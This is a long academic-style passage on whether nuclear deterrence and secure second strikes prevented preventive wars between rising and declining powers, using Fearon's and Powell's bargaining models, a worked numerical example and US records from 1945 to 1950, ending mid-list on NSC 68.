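# Nuclear deterrence as a brake on wars between rising and declining powers

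## Power transitions, preventive war and secure second strikes

Power transition theory is a family of explanations for the largest wars. They share the idea that states grow at different speeds, so the strongest state eventually loses its lead, and that great powers are most likely to fight in the years around that change. A power transition is a change in relative power in which a rising state approaches or overtakes the dominant one. It may lead to a hegemonic war, which is a war among the leading states that decides which of them sets the rules of the international order.

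Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, traces the idea that a shift in power can lead to war back to Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this caused in Sparta. Gilpin counts three hegemonic wars in the modern world: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War, with the Second as its continuation.

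No dominant state has fought a war with a near-equal since 1945, though two states have risen a long way. The Soviet Union came out of the Second World War in ruins and within a generation had nuclear forces to match the American ones, though scholars dispute whether its overall power ever came close. China was poor and had no nuclear weapons when its Communist Party took power in 1949. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, describe a world in which China joins the United States and Russia as a leading nuclear power. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, but China was not then a near-equal of the United States.

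One explanation is that nuclear forces able to survive a first strike made preventive war too destructive to be worth starting. If that is right, a technology that let one state destroy another's nuclear forces might make preventive war more likely again. Some analysts fear artificial intelligence could do this.

### Who is supposed to attack

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out the modern theory of power transitions in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler tested and amended it in 1980. In their version, the danger comes from a dissatisfied challenger. Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, describe how that danger develops. While the dominant state is far ahead, the challenger gives way. As the challenger closes the gap, it can resist demands but cannot yet impose its own. The dominant state has little reason to upset the existing order, which it designed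 to suit itself. At parity, each side can hope to win, and either may attack. If the challenger then pulls ahead and still dislikes the order, it will sooner or later press its demands, and the declining state may fight to keep what it has.

In power transition theory, parity and dissatisfaction make war possible but not certain. Organski and Kugler found that only half of the recorded transitions among major powers ended in a major war. This should make peaceful transitions in the nuclear age a little less puzzling. If each transition had an even chance of ending in war, two in a row would be peaceful one time in four, even without nuclear weapons.

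Gilpin emphasizes the international order itself. Territory, prestige and the rules of trade reflect the distribution of power when the leading states settled them. Power then grows unevenly, so the settlement matches the current distribution less and less, and a small crisis can set off a general war. His theory doesn't specify whether the rising or the declining state starts it, and he thinks historians often cannot tell. In the Greek case, he places the critical moment when Sparta's leaders came to believe that their position would worsen with time, after which they were deciding only when to fight.

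In his volume of the *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs*, Copeland argues that the state most likely to begin a major war is one that is militarily dominant but declining, above all when its leaders expect the decline to be deep and inevitable. He argues against Organski and Gilpin that a state that is still rising should wait, because it will get what it wants more easily and with smaller losses later, even if it wants status rather than safety. He adds that German leaders in both World Wars held off until they saw their country's position slipping, and that in seven major wars before 1900 the declining power brought on the fighting.

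The argument for waiting is strong, but it assumes that no one will attack the rising state while it waits. A rising state that expects to be attacked, or whose growth may be about to stall, has reasons to act early.

Scholars of power transitions and scholars of preventive war can both cite the First World War as support, depending on which pair of states they compare. Germany was a rising power relative to Britain, the leader it had recently overtaken, which fits Organski and Kugler's theory. But it was about to decline relative to Russia. According to Levy's *Preventive War*, German generals expected to remain able to beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might no longer win a war against Russia and France together.

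This disagreement affects which state nuclear deterrence had to restrain, and when. If the challenger is the danger, deterrence had to restrain Moscow, and later Beijing, as they approached parity, by which time the United States had a large arsenal that was hard to destroy. If the declining state is the danger, deterrence had to restrain Washington early, when an attack would have achieved most and the other side had few or no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Copeland's theory also implies that the Cold War was especially dangerous because there were only two great powers. He thinks a declining state needs marked military superiority before it will attack if there are several great powers, but with only one rival it may attack when the two are roughly equal, or even when it is the weaker. Part of the reason, as Levy explains it, is that a state weakened by war with its one great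 rival has no third power of similar size to fear.

### Preventive war and preemptive attack

A preventive war is one that a state begins now because it expects a worse balance of power later. Levy gives the example of Japan in 1904. Russia was enlarging its Far Eastern fleet, fortifying Port Arthur and completing the trans-Siberian railway, which would let it move far more force to East Asia. Japan attacked before these advantages could accumulate.

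A preemptive attacker, by contrast, believes that its enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first. Frederick II of Prussia invaded Saxony in August 1756 after learning that Austria and Russia were preparing to attack him in the next campaigning season. According to Levy, a state acting preventively wants war soon to avoid a worse one later, whereas a state acting preemptively does not want war but thinks it has no choice.

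Real decisions mix these motives with others, and Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive alone was sufficient. He says the motive is stronger when the shift in power is large or permanent. A fast shift also strengthens it, because the declining state has less time to rearm or find allies. So do sudden jumps, such as a rival's first nuclear weapon, which indices of population and industrial output miss. The underlying difficulty is what theorists call the commitment problem. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so a bargain that both sides prefer to war may fail.

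The losses from fighting now weigh against the motive for preventive war. Levy quotes Bismarck comparing preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". Many declining states have chosen not to fight. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, half a century before the atomic bomb. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from getting the bomb.

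### What makes a second strike secure

In 1941 the United States stationed B-17 bombers in the Philippines, hoping to deter Japan. The bombers instead gave Japan a reason to attack first. They were lined up for take-off, unprotected and within reach, and Japan struck them on the ground, according to a lecture by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025).

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces and their command system rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate effectively. A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. When both sides have one, the result is mutual vulnerability, better known as mutual assured destruction.

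Many people in the 1950s assumed that this condition followed automatically once both sides had the bomb. Wohlstetter (1958) attacked that assumption in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. A commentator had written that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten bombers with hydrogen bombs, Soviet aggression would be madness. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Even with the bombers at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters, he estimated that any one of them had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

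In his account, a retaliatory force has to clear six hurdles. In peacetime it must operate safely and affordably. In war it must survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. The probabilities of clearing the wartime hurdles multiply, so a weapon with an 80 percent chance at each of the five has only about a 33 percent chance of clearing them all.

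States have found several ways over the hurdle of survival, each with a weakness of its own:

- Hardened silos put missiles underground behind concrete and steel, so that an attacker has to land a warhead very close. Their positions are no secret, and they protect less as missiles become more accurate.
- Mobile launchers on roads or rails keep moving, which forces an attacker to find them first and hit them before they leave. Wohlstetter worried about the accidents and the political trouble that come with driving nuclear weapons around in peacetime.
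- Submarines hide in the ocean for weeks at a time. They are the hardest to find, but an order to fire may also have trouble reaching them.

All of these forces use command links and warning systems. If an attack kills the leaders or cuts their communications, the surviving missiles may go unused. Early warning lets bombers take off and missiles leave their silos before the attacking warheads arrive, but it also creates a risk that someone launches on a false alarm.

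For deterrence, survivability, the likelihood that enough of a force outlasts an attack, matters more than the number of warheads. Suppose one state keeps 1,000 warheads at a few airfields, where an attacker can destroy 99 per cent of them, leaving ten. A state with 100 warheads, half of them on submarines that nobody can find, keeps fifty. Numbers still matter, because extra targets use up an attacker's weapons and extra surviving warheads help to saturate defences, but ten warheads on one missile in one silo are a single target. Smaller nuclear powers follow the same reasoning today. In *Stability under Pressure*, the Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar (2026) describes her country's modernisation as a search for survivability and redundancy more than for a bigger arsenal, and counts AI-aided surveillance among the pressures behind it.

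None of these protections is permanent. According to *The New Era of Counterforce*, disarming strikes were nearly impossible for much of the nuclear age because states could harden and conceal their weapons, but advances in accuracy and remote sensing are now weakening both defences.

### The stability-instability paradox

If two states have secure second strikes, neither can gain by a nuclear attack, and each may therefore feel freer to fight with conventional weapons. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, credits the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart with a clear statement of this stability-instability paradox in 1956. Scholars more often associate it with Glenn Snyder, who worked through the logic in 1965 without using the name. *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* quotes Snyder's view that the Soviet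 Union could still undertake a range of minor ventures "with impunity". American strategists feared a larger venture, a conventional invasion of Western Europe, and many wanted to deter it by making any war there more likely to turn nuclear.

India and Pakistan are the usual modern example. BASIC, a British think tank, cites India's strikes on Pakistani-held territory in 2019 and 2025 as limited crises between nuclear-armed states. But the two countries are only loosely comparable to the superpowers. *India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) notes that they have small arsenals, protect no allies with them, and face much more outside pressure to stop than Washington or Moscow ever did.

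The stability-instability paradox is a problem for the nuclear explanation of the long peace, because every hegemonic war in history has been conventional. If secure second strikes deterred only nuclear attack, a rising and a declining power could still fight a conventional war on the scale of the First World War. For the explanation to work, leaders must believe that a large conventional war between them would probably not stay conventional. Gilpin thought so, and doubted that two nuclear powers could keep a war limited. But the more firmly leaders believe it, the less the paradox applies, at least to wars big enough to change who leads. A defender of both ideas has to argue that the fear of escalation is weak in a border clash but strong in a struggle for primacy, which is plausible but needs evidence.

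### Two claims about the nuclear peace

The thesis tested here is that the Soviet Union and China rose without a hegemonic war because secure second strikes made such a war too destructive for either side to start. This is narrower than the familiar claim that nuclear weapons kept the peace. The narrow claim requires a high probability that an attacker would suffer devastating nuclear retaliation, which depends on the victim's forces surviving the attack. On the broad claim, a low probability may be enough. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes optimists who hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, since no sane leader accepts even a small chance of losing cities.

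The two claims differ on what happens when forces are vulnerable. If the narrow claim is true, the temptation to attack should have been greatest before the rising state's arsenal could survive a first strike, and it should return if that arsenal becomes vulnerable again. If the broad claim is true, even a few vulnerable bombs would have provided most of the protection against attack, and better counterforce would reduce it only slightly.

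Kugler and Zagare suggest that the peace of the nuclear era may show only that the conditions for a great war, parity together with a dissatisfied challenger, never came about. They also point out that people could have credited alliances and the balance of power with the long peace before 1914. ISSF's *Policy Roundtable 1-4* summarises archival work by Brendan Green, Austin Long, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found that the United States never fully accepted mutual vulnerability and spent heavily for decades trying to escape it. That could mean that American leaders doubted the Soviet second strike was secure, or that they believed it was secure and disliked that.

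The dates are the hardest problem for the narrow claim. Kugler and Zagare report a well-known model by the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito in which the superpowers reach stable mutual deterrence only around 1974. One can argue for an earlier year, but not for 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, or for the years of American monopoly before it. Something else must explain why the United States did not attack then, and it may also explain later peace that is credited to secure second strikes.

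## Formal models: why shifting power causes war and what retaliation changes

Because war destroys lives and wealth, two sides that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that gives each at least what it expects from fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments sometimes fail to find one, and gives two main answers. Governments may hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, because a bluff can win them better terms. Or they may understand each other perfectly but have no way to hold each other to a deal, which is the commitment problem.

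Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses the 1930s to show that uncertainty about an opponent's aims does not explain every war. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, which helps to explain their concessions. But they went to war after becoming surer that nothing they could accept would satisfy him. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning more should have made a settlement easier.

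### A promise the rising state cannot keep

Fearon imagines two states that repeatedly divide a prize, such as territory or influence. In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war decides every later division. Both states care less about the future than the present, so a payoff one period away is worth a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the same payoff today. A prize that yields 1 per period is then worth 1/(1 − δ) in total.

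Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ its higher chance from the next period on, and c the cost of a war to the declining state. The reasoning starts with the next period and works back:

1. Once the rising state is stronger, it will offer only enough to make its rival indifferent between accepting and fighting. The declining state can then expect (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c, or zero if that figure is negative, since nobody can take more than the whole prize.
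2. The most the rising state can pay for peace today is the whole of today's prize, which is 1. Accepting peace is therefore worth at most 1 plus δ times what the declining state can expect next period.
3. Fighting today is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

The declining state attacks if fighting today is worth more than peace. Fearon reduces this condition to δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², which holds when the loss of power is large compared with the cost of war. His formula omits the constraint that a state cannot demand more than the whole prize, so it overstates the appeal of preventive war when war is costly.

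The declining state in this model fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, though it need not expect a later attack. Neither state misjudges the other or wants war for its own sake. Fearon gives the example of Iraq in 1990. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of so much oil would have given it leverage over American policy.

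Fearon applies the same reasoning to 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to promise Austria that they would not press too hard in the Balkans, but once Russia was stronger, it would have pressed harder and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon doubts that this logic alone produced the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The logic did make them more willing to risk war.

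A rising state can sometimes escape the problem by giving away part of its new strength. In the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains, which reduced the others' incentive to attack. A growing population or economy seems harder to hand over.

### A worked example

If the prize yields 1 per period and the discount factor is 0.9, the whole prize is worth 10. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 now, but only 0.4 from the next period on. War now gives it 7 − c, where c is its loss from fighting. Peace gives it at most 1 now, plus 0.9 times the larger of zero and 4 − c.

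Suppose war reduces the declining state's payoff by 2, leaving it with 5. Peace would give it at most 2.8, so it attacks, even though both sides would prefer some other deals to war. If the declining state took 0.6 of the prize in every period and the rising state took 0.4, their total payoffs would be 6 and 4, compared with 5 and at most 3 from war. But next period the rising state could cut its rival's share to 0.2 without giving it a reason to fight. Both sides can see this today, so the declining state can't rely on a promise of 0.6.

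A more expensive war is less tempting. Once the cost passes 4, the declining state can no longer gain anything by threatening to fight next period, and peace is worth only the 1 it receives today. War then pays as long as 7 − c is more than 1, which means that c must be below 6. (Fearon's formula would put the limit at 24.)

If power does not shift, the state that was declining would win with probability 0.7 in both periods. War still costs 2, so fighting is worth 5 to that state, as before. But its position next period is also worth 5, so peace can be worth as much as 1 plus 4.5, or 5.5. The states can split the prize equally for ever, which gives each of them 5. That is as much as the stronger state expects from war and more than the weaker one does. A slightly larger share would make the stronger state strictly prefer peace.

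Even a small decline brings the war back, because under Fearon's rules the rising state dictates the terms and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. With a cost of 2, a fall from 0.7 to just below 0.64 is enough.

In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers. It has to give the rising state as much as the rising state could get by fighting, and it keeps the rest. If the rising state would lose k by fighting, the declining state keeps 4 + k from the next period on, and peace today can be worth up to 4.6 + 0.9k to it. The declining state gains from war now only if c is below 2.4 − 0.9k. With c at 2, it attacks only if its rival would lose less than about 0.44 by fighting.

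Powell's general condition is that war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. No form of bargaining can then keep the peace. In the example, if the costs of war fall between Powell's limit and 6, the outcome depends on who can dictate terms.

### Adding retaliation

Now suppose the rising state has nuclear weapons. The retaliation probability, s, is the chance that an attacker suffers devastating nuclear retaliation. If the attacker would lose 100 from such retaliation, ten times the value of the whole prize, the expected cost of war becomes c = 2 + 100s.

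| Retaliation probability | Expected cost of war | Value of war now | Most that peace is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 5 | 2.8 | War |
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 1.9 | War |
| 2% | 4 | 3 | 1 | War |
| 4% | 6 | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| 5% | 7 | 0 | 1 | Peace |
| 10% | 12 | −5 | 1 | Peace |

Under Fearon's rule, preventive war is no longer worthwhile once s exceeds 4 per cent. Under Powell's bargaining rule the threshold is at most 0.4 per cent, so 4 per cent is the more cautious figure. The threshold also depends on how much damage retaliation would do. If the damage would be only 20, because the victim has a few small bombs, the threshold is 20 per cent. If it would be 1,000, the threshold is 0.4 per cent even under Fearon's rule.

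Even a threshold of 4 per cent is hard for an attacker to meet. Suppose that the victim has ten missiles, that one surviving missile is enough for devastating retaliation, and that the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each missile. If the chances are independent, at least one missile survives about 65 per cent of the time. To push s below 4 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99.6 per cent chance of destroying each missile, or about 99.96 per cent if the victim had a hundred.

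But the chances may not be independent. A single discovery, such as a way to track every launcher or cut the command links, could expose the whole force at once. Extra missiles of the same kind then add much less safety than they would if the chances were independent.

Waltz makes a similar argument without the algebra in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He recalls that in 1962 the American Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba with an air strike, but would not guarantee destroying all of them. He asks how military advisers can promise complete success when a small error may bring such a heavy penalty. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he argues that a state in a conventional world can sensibly attack if it thinks success is probable, but in a nuclear world it must think success is assured.

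The example therefore supports the broad claim about the nuclear peace, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, over the narrow claim that deterrence needs a secure second strike. This holds only if the expected damage is large enough. A state with a few bombs and no reliable way to deliver them might have neither a high s nor the ability to inflict a very large loss.

Retaliation can also deter a conventional war, but then s must include the chance of escalation. If the war has a 20 per cent chance of turning nuclear, and the victim would then have a 50 per cent chance of being able to retaliate effectively, s is 10 per cent. The escalation risk behind the stability-instability paradox can therefore be modest and still rule out a large preventive war.

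### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares preemption to a problem between two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Each would rather leave the other alone than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A settlement between states fails in the same way if attacking first raises the chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize.

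Powell shows that a first-strike advantage is also a problem of shifting power. A state that negotiates today gives its rival the chance to strike first tomorrow, so it loses some of its strength by waiting.

Devastating retaliation makes this condition very hard to meet. The gain from striking first cannot exceed the value of the whole prize, and in the example retaliation does ten times that much damage. But if the first strike also removes the enemy's ability to retaliate, the attacker avoids most of that damage and might also have a better chance of winning.

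Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. Europe's leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same military technology before July. He thinks such an advantage more often makes an existing dispute harder to settle, because fewer agreements are safe from a surprise attack.

### What the threshold assumes

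The 4 per cent figure applies to a government that acts as a single person, compares expected values and is neutral toward risk. It can only attack or accept the offer. A real declining state can also rearm, find allies or hope that its rival's growth will stall. Any of these would make peace worth more and lower the threshold.

Real governments may also reason badly. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of a debate between Waltz and the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes Sagan's main objection to this kind of model, which is that large military organisations control nuclear weapons and follow their own routines and biases. Sagan thinks that officers are particularly drawn to preventive war, and that militaries left to themselves may fail to build forces that can survive an attack. If he is right, an attacker may strike even when s is above the threshold, and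 a victim may let s fall without noticing.

The model also assumes that both sides know s. A government that thinks s is equally likely to be zero or 10 per cent should act as if it were 5 per cent, and hold back. But if overconfident planners tell it that s is 1 per cent, it attacks. An error of a few percentage points is enough to change the decision, and planners have no past nuclear war against which to check their estimates.

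Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War shows why governments may be unable to correct such errors by talking. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff put the chance of victory at about one in two, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan had better intelligence, but telling Russia how it meant to win might have spoiled the plan.

Nuclear forces raise the same difficulty. A state cannot easily prove that its missiles would survive a first strike without helping an attacker find them, and an attacker that has learned to find them cannot prove it without prompting the owner to move them.

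### What the declining state's own arsenal changes

The discussion so far has covered only the rising state's weapons, which increase the harm the declining state would suffer if it attacked. The declining state's own ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack limits what it can lose if it stays at peace.

A state may rationally fight a war from which it expects no profit if the alternative is worse, as Robert Jervis points out in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). Suppose that in the example decline would end in conquest, which the declining state counts as a loss of 10, and that losing a war now would also end in conquest. War now is then worth 4 − c and peace is worth −8. The state attacks unless c exceeds 12, so the threshold for s rises from 4 to 10 per cent.

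A secure second-strike force removes most of a declining state's fear of a rising rival. Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that a state with a deterrent no longer needs to fight for its security, or to hold extra territory for a defence in depth, because it can punish any invader, however strong the invader becomes.

In his 1988 article, Waltz called nuclear weapons absolute rather than relative. A conventional army's value depends on how it compares with the enemy's. But he thinks that once neither of two nuclear powers can confidently disarm the other, further comparison of their strategic forces becomes irrelevant.

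Jervis developed a similar argument from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. If both sides have secure second strikes, each can protect itself without taking away the other's protection. The leading state can then watch its rival grow without expecting to be destroyed as a result.

The size of this effect depends on what the arsenal protects. If it guarantees the declining state a share of the prize worth 3, both in peace and after a lost war, then peace is worth 3.7, war is worth 7.9 − c, and the threshold falls from 4 to 2.2 per cent. The guarantee would presumably cover the homeland and perhaps close allies, but not necessarily trade rules, distant bases or prestige.

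In Fearon's model, a declining state fears a worse peace rather than an invasion. In Gilpin's theory, great powers fight over who runs the international order. A nuclear deterrent that protects a government's homeland removes only part of these reasons to fight, and Waltz agrees that deterrent forces cannot deter everything. The deterrent removes more of the reason to fight when a government fears for its survival.

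In *Just Like Yesterday*, Avey (2023) describes the theory of the nuclear revolution, which grew out of such arguments. The theory holds that military victory is impossible when each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so states should be more secure and less likely to compete. The scholars he reviews reply that nuclear-armed states still have strong incentives to compete. Historians have since tested the theory against government records.

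The declining state's own arsenal may explain why the United States did not start a preventive war before the Soviet Union had a second-strike capability. American atomic bombs may have made future Soviet growth less frightening, and so weakened the motive to attack. But American leaders would have had to be confident that their own force would remain usable, which Wohlstetter questioned in 1958.

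Powell points out that a state may also choose war if deterring a rival for ever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat now. Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, argues that nuclear weapons offer security at reasonable cost. If so, a declining state has less reason to fight just to escape the expense of permanent defence.

### Crises as contests in risk-taking

Two states that can destroy each other still have disputes, but neither can easily threaten to deliberately start an all-out nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that their crises become contests in risk-taking. Each side takes steps, such as moving troops or blockading a port, that make the crisis more likely to escalate beyond their control. The side that can bear more of the risk has the advantage.

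If the possible loss from war is again 100, a state that values winning the dispute at 3 would accept a risk of war of up to 3 per cent rather than give way, and a state that values it at 1 would accept only 1 per cent. If both knew these values, the second would give way at once. But each has reason to exaggerate its resolve, so they may have to raise the risk of war to find out which will yield. Fearon cites models by Powell and others in which a rational state runs a real risk of war to prove that it is willing to fight.

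If resolve decides disputes, a rising rival's growing economy or army matters less, which weakens the declining power's motive for preventive war. But every crisis adds a chance of disaster. Ten crises, each with an independent 1 per cent risk, carry a combined risk of almost 10 per cent.

The reviewer in The National Interest uses this argument against Waltz, who writes as if one state starts a war and the threat of retaliation stops it. The reviewer notes that in 1939 Hitler was not trying to start a war with Britain, and Britain did not want one with Germany. Each hoped the other would give way over Poland. Nuclear weapons might have restrained either side, but each might also have stood firm because it expected the other to be afraid. A rising state that believed Waltz might press its demands harder.

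Schelling also feared that rational opponents could reason their way into a surprise attack, each striking because it expected the other to strike. According to Fearon, Powell argued in 1989 that rational adversaries would not fall into this spiral. That makes deliberate risk-taking the greater worry, at least between governments as rational as those in the models.

### Why parity might still lead to war

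Kugler and Zagare argue that the enormous destruction of a nuclear war does not make parity safe. In their model, two states can each accept the existing order or challenge it. Each would most like to win without a fight, then to keep the status quo, then to fight a war, and least of all to let the other side win. At parity, each can hurt the other and would rather fight than submit.

If both leaders judge their strength correctly and think several moves ahead, neither challenges the other, because each expects resistance. Kugler and Zagare assume that a leader who accepts risk overrates his own state's strength and so expects the other side to give in. If he is also dissatisfied, he issues a challenge. An opponent that avoids risk capitulates, but any other opponent resists, and the result is a war that the challenger did not expect.

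A satisfied leader has no reason to challenge the order, however much he likes risk. Parity also doesn't lead to war if both leaders are risk-neutral or risk-averse. Kugler and Zagare think most leaders of major powers are probably risk-neutral, which is one reason great wars are rare. Before parity, the challenger's attitude to risk makes no difference as long as the dominant state is satisfied.

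Kugler and Zagare disagree with Waltz about how the absolute scale of possible losses in war affects leaders' decisions. Waltz thinks the possible loss of several cities is enough to make leaders stop calculating advantages and look for ways to avoid the risk. Kugler and Zagare assume that leaders still pursue marginal gains, as they did before 1945, however large the losses could be. They point out that American presidents since Kennedy worried about missile gaps and windows of vulnerability, which should not have mattered if mutual destruction was certain. Waltz calls the continued buildup of weapons a puzzle and says its explanation lies inside the two countries.

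Kugler and Zagare's conclusion depends partly on how they set up their model. They rank outcomes from 4 down to 1, so a war that kills a thousand people can have the same rank as a war that destroys both countries. The ranking therefore cannot show whether a larger possible loss would make a risk-taker more careful. In the worked example, a larger loss would do so because the calculation includes the size of the loss.

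Their warning is more convincing as a point about perception. A risk-taking leader may put s at 1 per cent when it is really 50, and raising the true figure to 90 will not restrain him if he ignores it. Because he leads a challenger, the retaliation he should fear comes from the dominant state. The rising side's secure second strike, which matters most for deterring preventive war, therefore does not protect against this danger.

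Kugler and Zagare conclude that efforts to regain superiority are unwise. They find that a transition is most stable at equality, and think that failed attempts to get ahead reduce trust and commitment to the existing order. In their view, lasting stability depends more on a political settlement than on better weapons.

### When the nuclear programme is the shift in power

The commitment problem is especially sharp when a rising state is about to acquire nuclear weapons. In the example, let s be zero today and 50 per cent next period. War today costs 2 and is worth 5. From next period, the arsenal makes war irrational and the declining state can no longer credibly threaten to fight, so peace is worth only 1 instead of 2.8. This makes war today more tempting.

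Levy lists several cases in which governments acted on this temptation or debated doing so. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. American officials discussed a strike on North Korea's nuclear sites in 1994. American leaders also relied heavily on the fear of an Iraqi bomb to justify the wars of 1991 and especially 2003.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), explain why a nuclear programme doesn't always lead to war. Earlier models treated the growth of power as something that happens to a state. But a government chooses to build a bomb, and its rival may see the work in time. If the rival can see it and would gain by attacking, the government expects an attack and doesn't build, so the threat of preventive war keeps the peace without being carried out.

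War becomes possible when a state cannot tell whether its rival is building nuclear weapons. The rival may then try to build them in secret and reveal them only once they are finished. Knowing this, the first state may attack on doubtful evidence. The more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not building weapons, because a state facing an effective attack has more reason to avoid provoking one. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

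Waltz adds practical reasons for restraint in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Early in a programme, an attacker can strike without fear of a nuclear reply, but the victim can rebuild, and the attacker must then strike again or occupy the country. Later in the programme, the attacker cannot be sure that the victim has no usable warheads. Waltz thought Israel's 1981 strike had made Arab states more determined to get the bomb and more careful to hide their work.

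The damage from a conventional war also matters. Debs and Monteiro argue in their later book *Nuclear Politics* (2017) that a state is better able to complete a nuclear programme if it is strong enough to do serious damage to an attacker or has a powerful ally to protect it. In the worked example, a war that does more than 6 in damage to the declining state is not worth starting, even when s is zero. A large enough army could do that much damage without nuclear weapons.

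## American records, 1945 to 1962: why no preventive war on the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had such an army in 1945, and much of it was in central Europe. It had no atomic bomb until August 1949, and for more than a decade after that it could not be confident that its nuclear forces would survive an American attack. If nothing but a secure second strike deters preventive war, these should have been the most dangerous years of the Cold War. American officials did discuss attacking first, and their records show why they decided against it.

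### The advocates, 1945 to 1950

General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime atomic bomb project, argued in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would not let any unfriendly country make atomic weapons, and would destroy that country's ability to make them before it became a threat.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly to push the Soviet Union into a world government. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. According to *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, he favoured only a conditional threat of war, which he hoped would make war unnecessary. In Debs and Monteiro's model, such a threat can work without war if the threatening state can see what its rival is building. American intelligence could see little of the Soviet program,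 and the first Soviet test came years earlier than most American analysts had expected.

The argument became public in August 1950, while American troops were fighting in Korea. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, suggested that the United States should consider starting a war for the sake of peace. Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, said he was ready to bomb the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Time's *Background For War* reported that people kept talking about preventive war even after Truman had quieted his officials.

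Official papers probably understate how much support preventive war had. Gentile writes that such thinking was widespread among American military planners, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans strongly believed in never striking first. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Wasting Asset* (1988), finds it in many parts of the government and argues that fear of losing the nuclear advantage shaped American policy until about 1954. Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) covers the question to 1955.

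### Too few bombs and too large an army

In mid-1948 the United States had about fifty atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. The Soviets could not retaliate against American cities, so fear of retaliation cannot explain why Truman did not attack.

The military obstacle was that an atomic attack would probably not have won the war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a committee in 1948 to study the question. According to Holloway, the committee concluded in its May 1949 report that dropping atomic bombs on seventy cities would not be enough to bring down the Soviet Union, and the Chiefs built their next emergency war plan on that assumption. The committee expected the bombing to kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

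The Soviet army could not reach the United States, but it could punish an American attack by occupying Western Europe, the region the United States most wanted to protect. In terms of the worked example, that loss might have been large enough to rule out war even without nuclear retaliation.

### NSC 68 and the case against war

By June 1950 the United States had almost three hundred bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union could attack American cities only by sending bombers on one-way missions or by smuggling bombs into American harbours on merchant ships.

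That spring, a team under Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, reviewed American strategy. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought war had become much more likely since the previous autumn. His team's report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950), put the Soviet stockpile at 10 to 20 bombs in mid-1950 and projected 200 by mid-1954. It said that a hundred bombs on American targets would seriously damage the country, and warned of a disastrous situation in 1954 if policy did not change.

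These are the conditions under which theorists expect preventive war. A state with a large but temporary advantage could name the year in which it expected to lose it. Nitze's team considered four courses of action: continuing as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of strength. They called one argument for war powerful, namely that only the crisis of war might get the free world to mobilise in time. They still rejected it, and in the chapter on possible courses of action they gave these reasons:

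- Atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender.
- Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia. A long war would follow, and it would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe.
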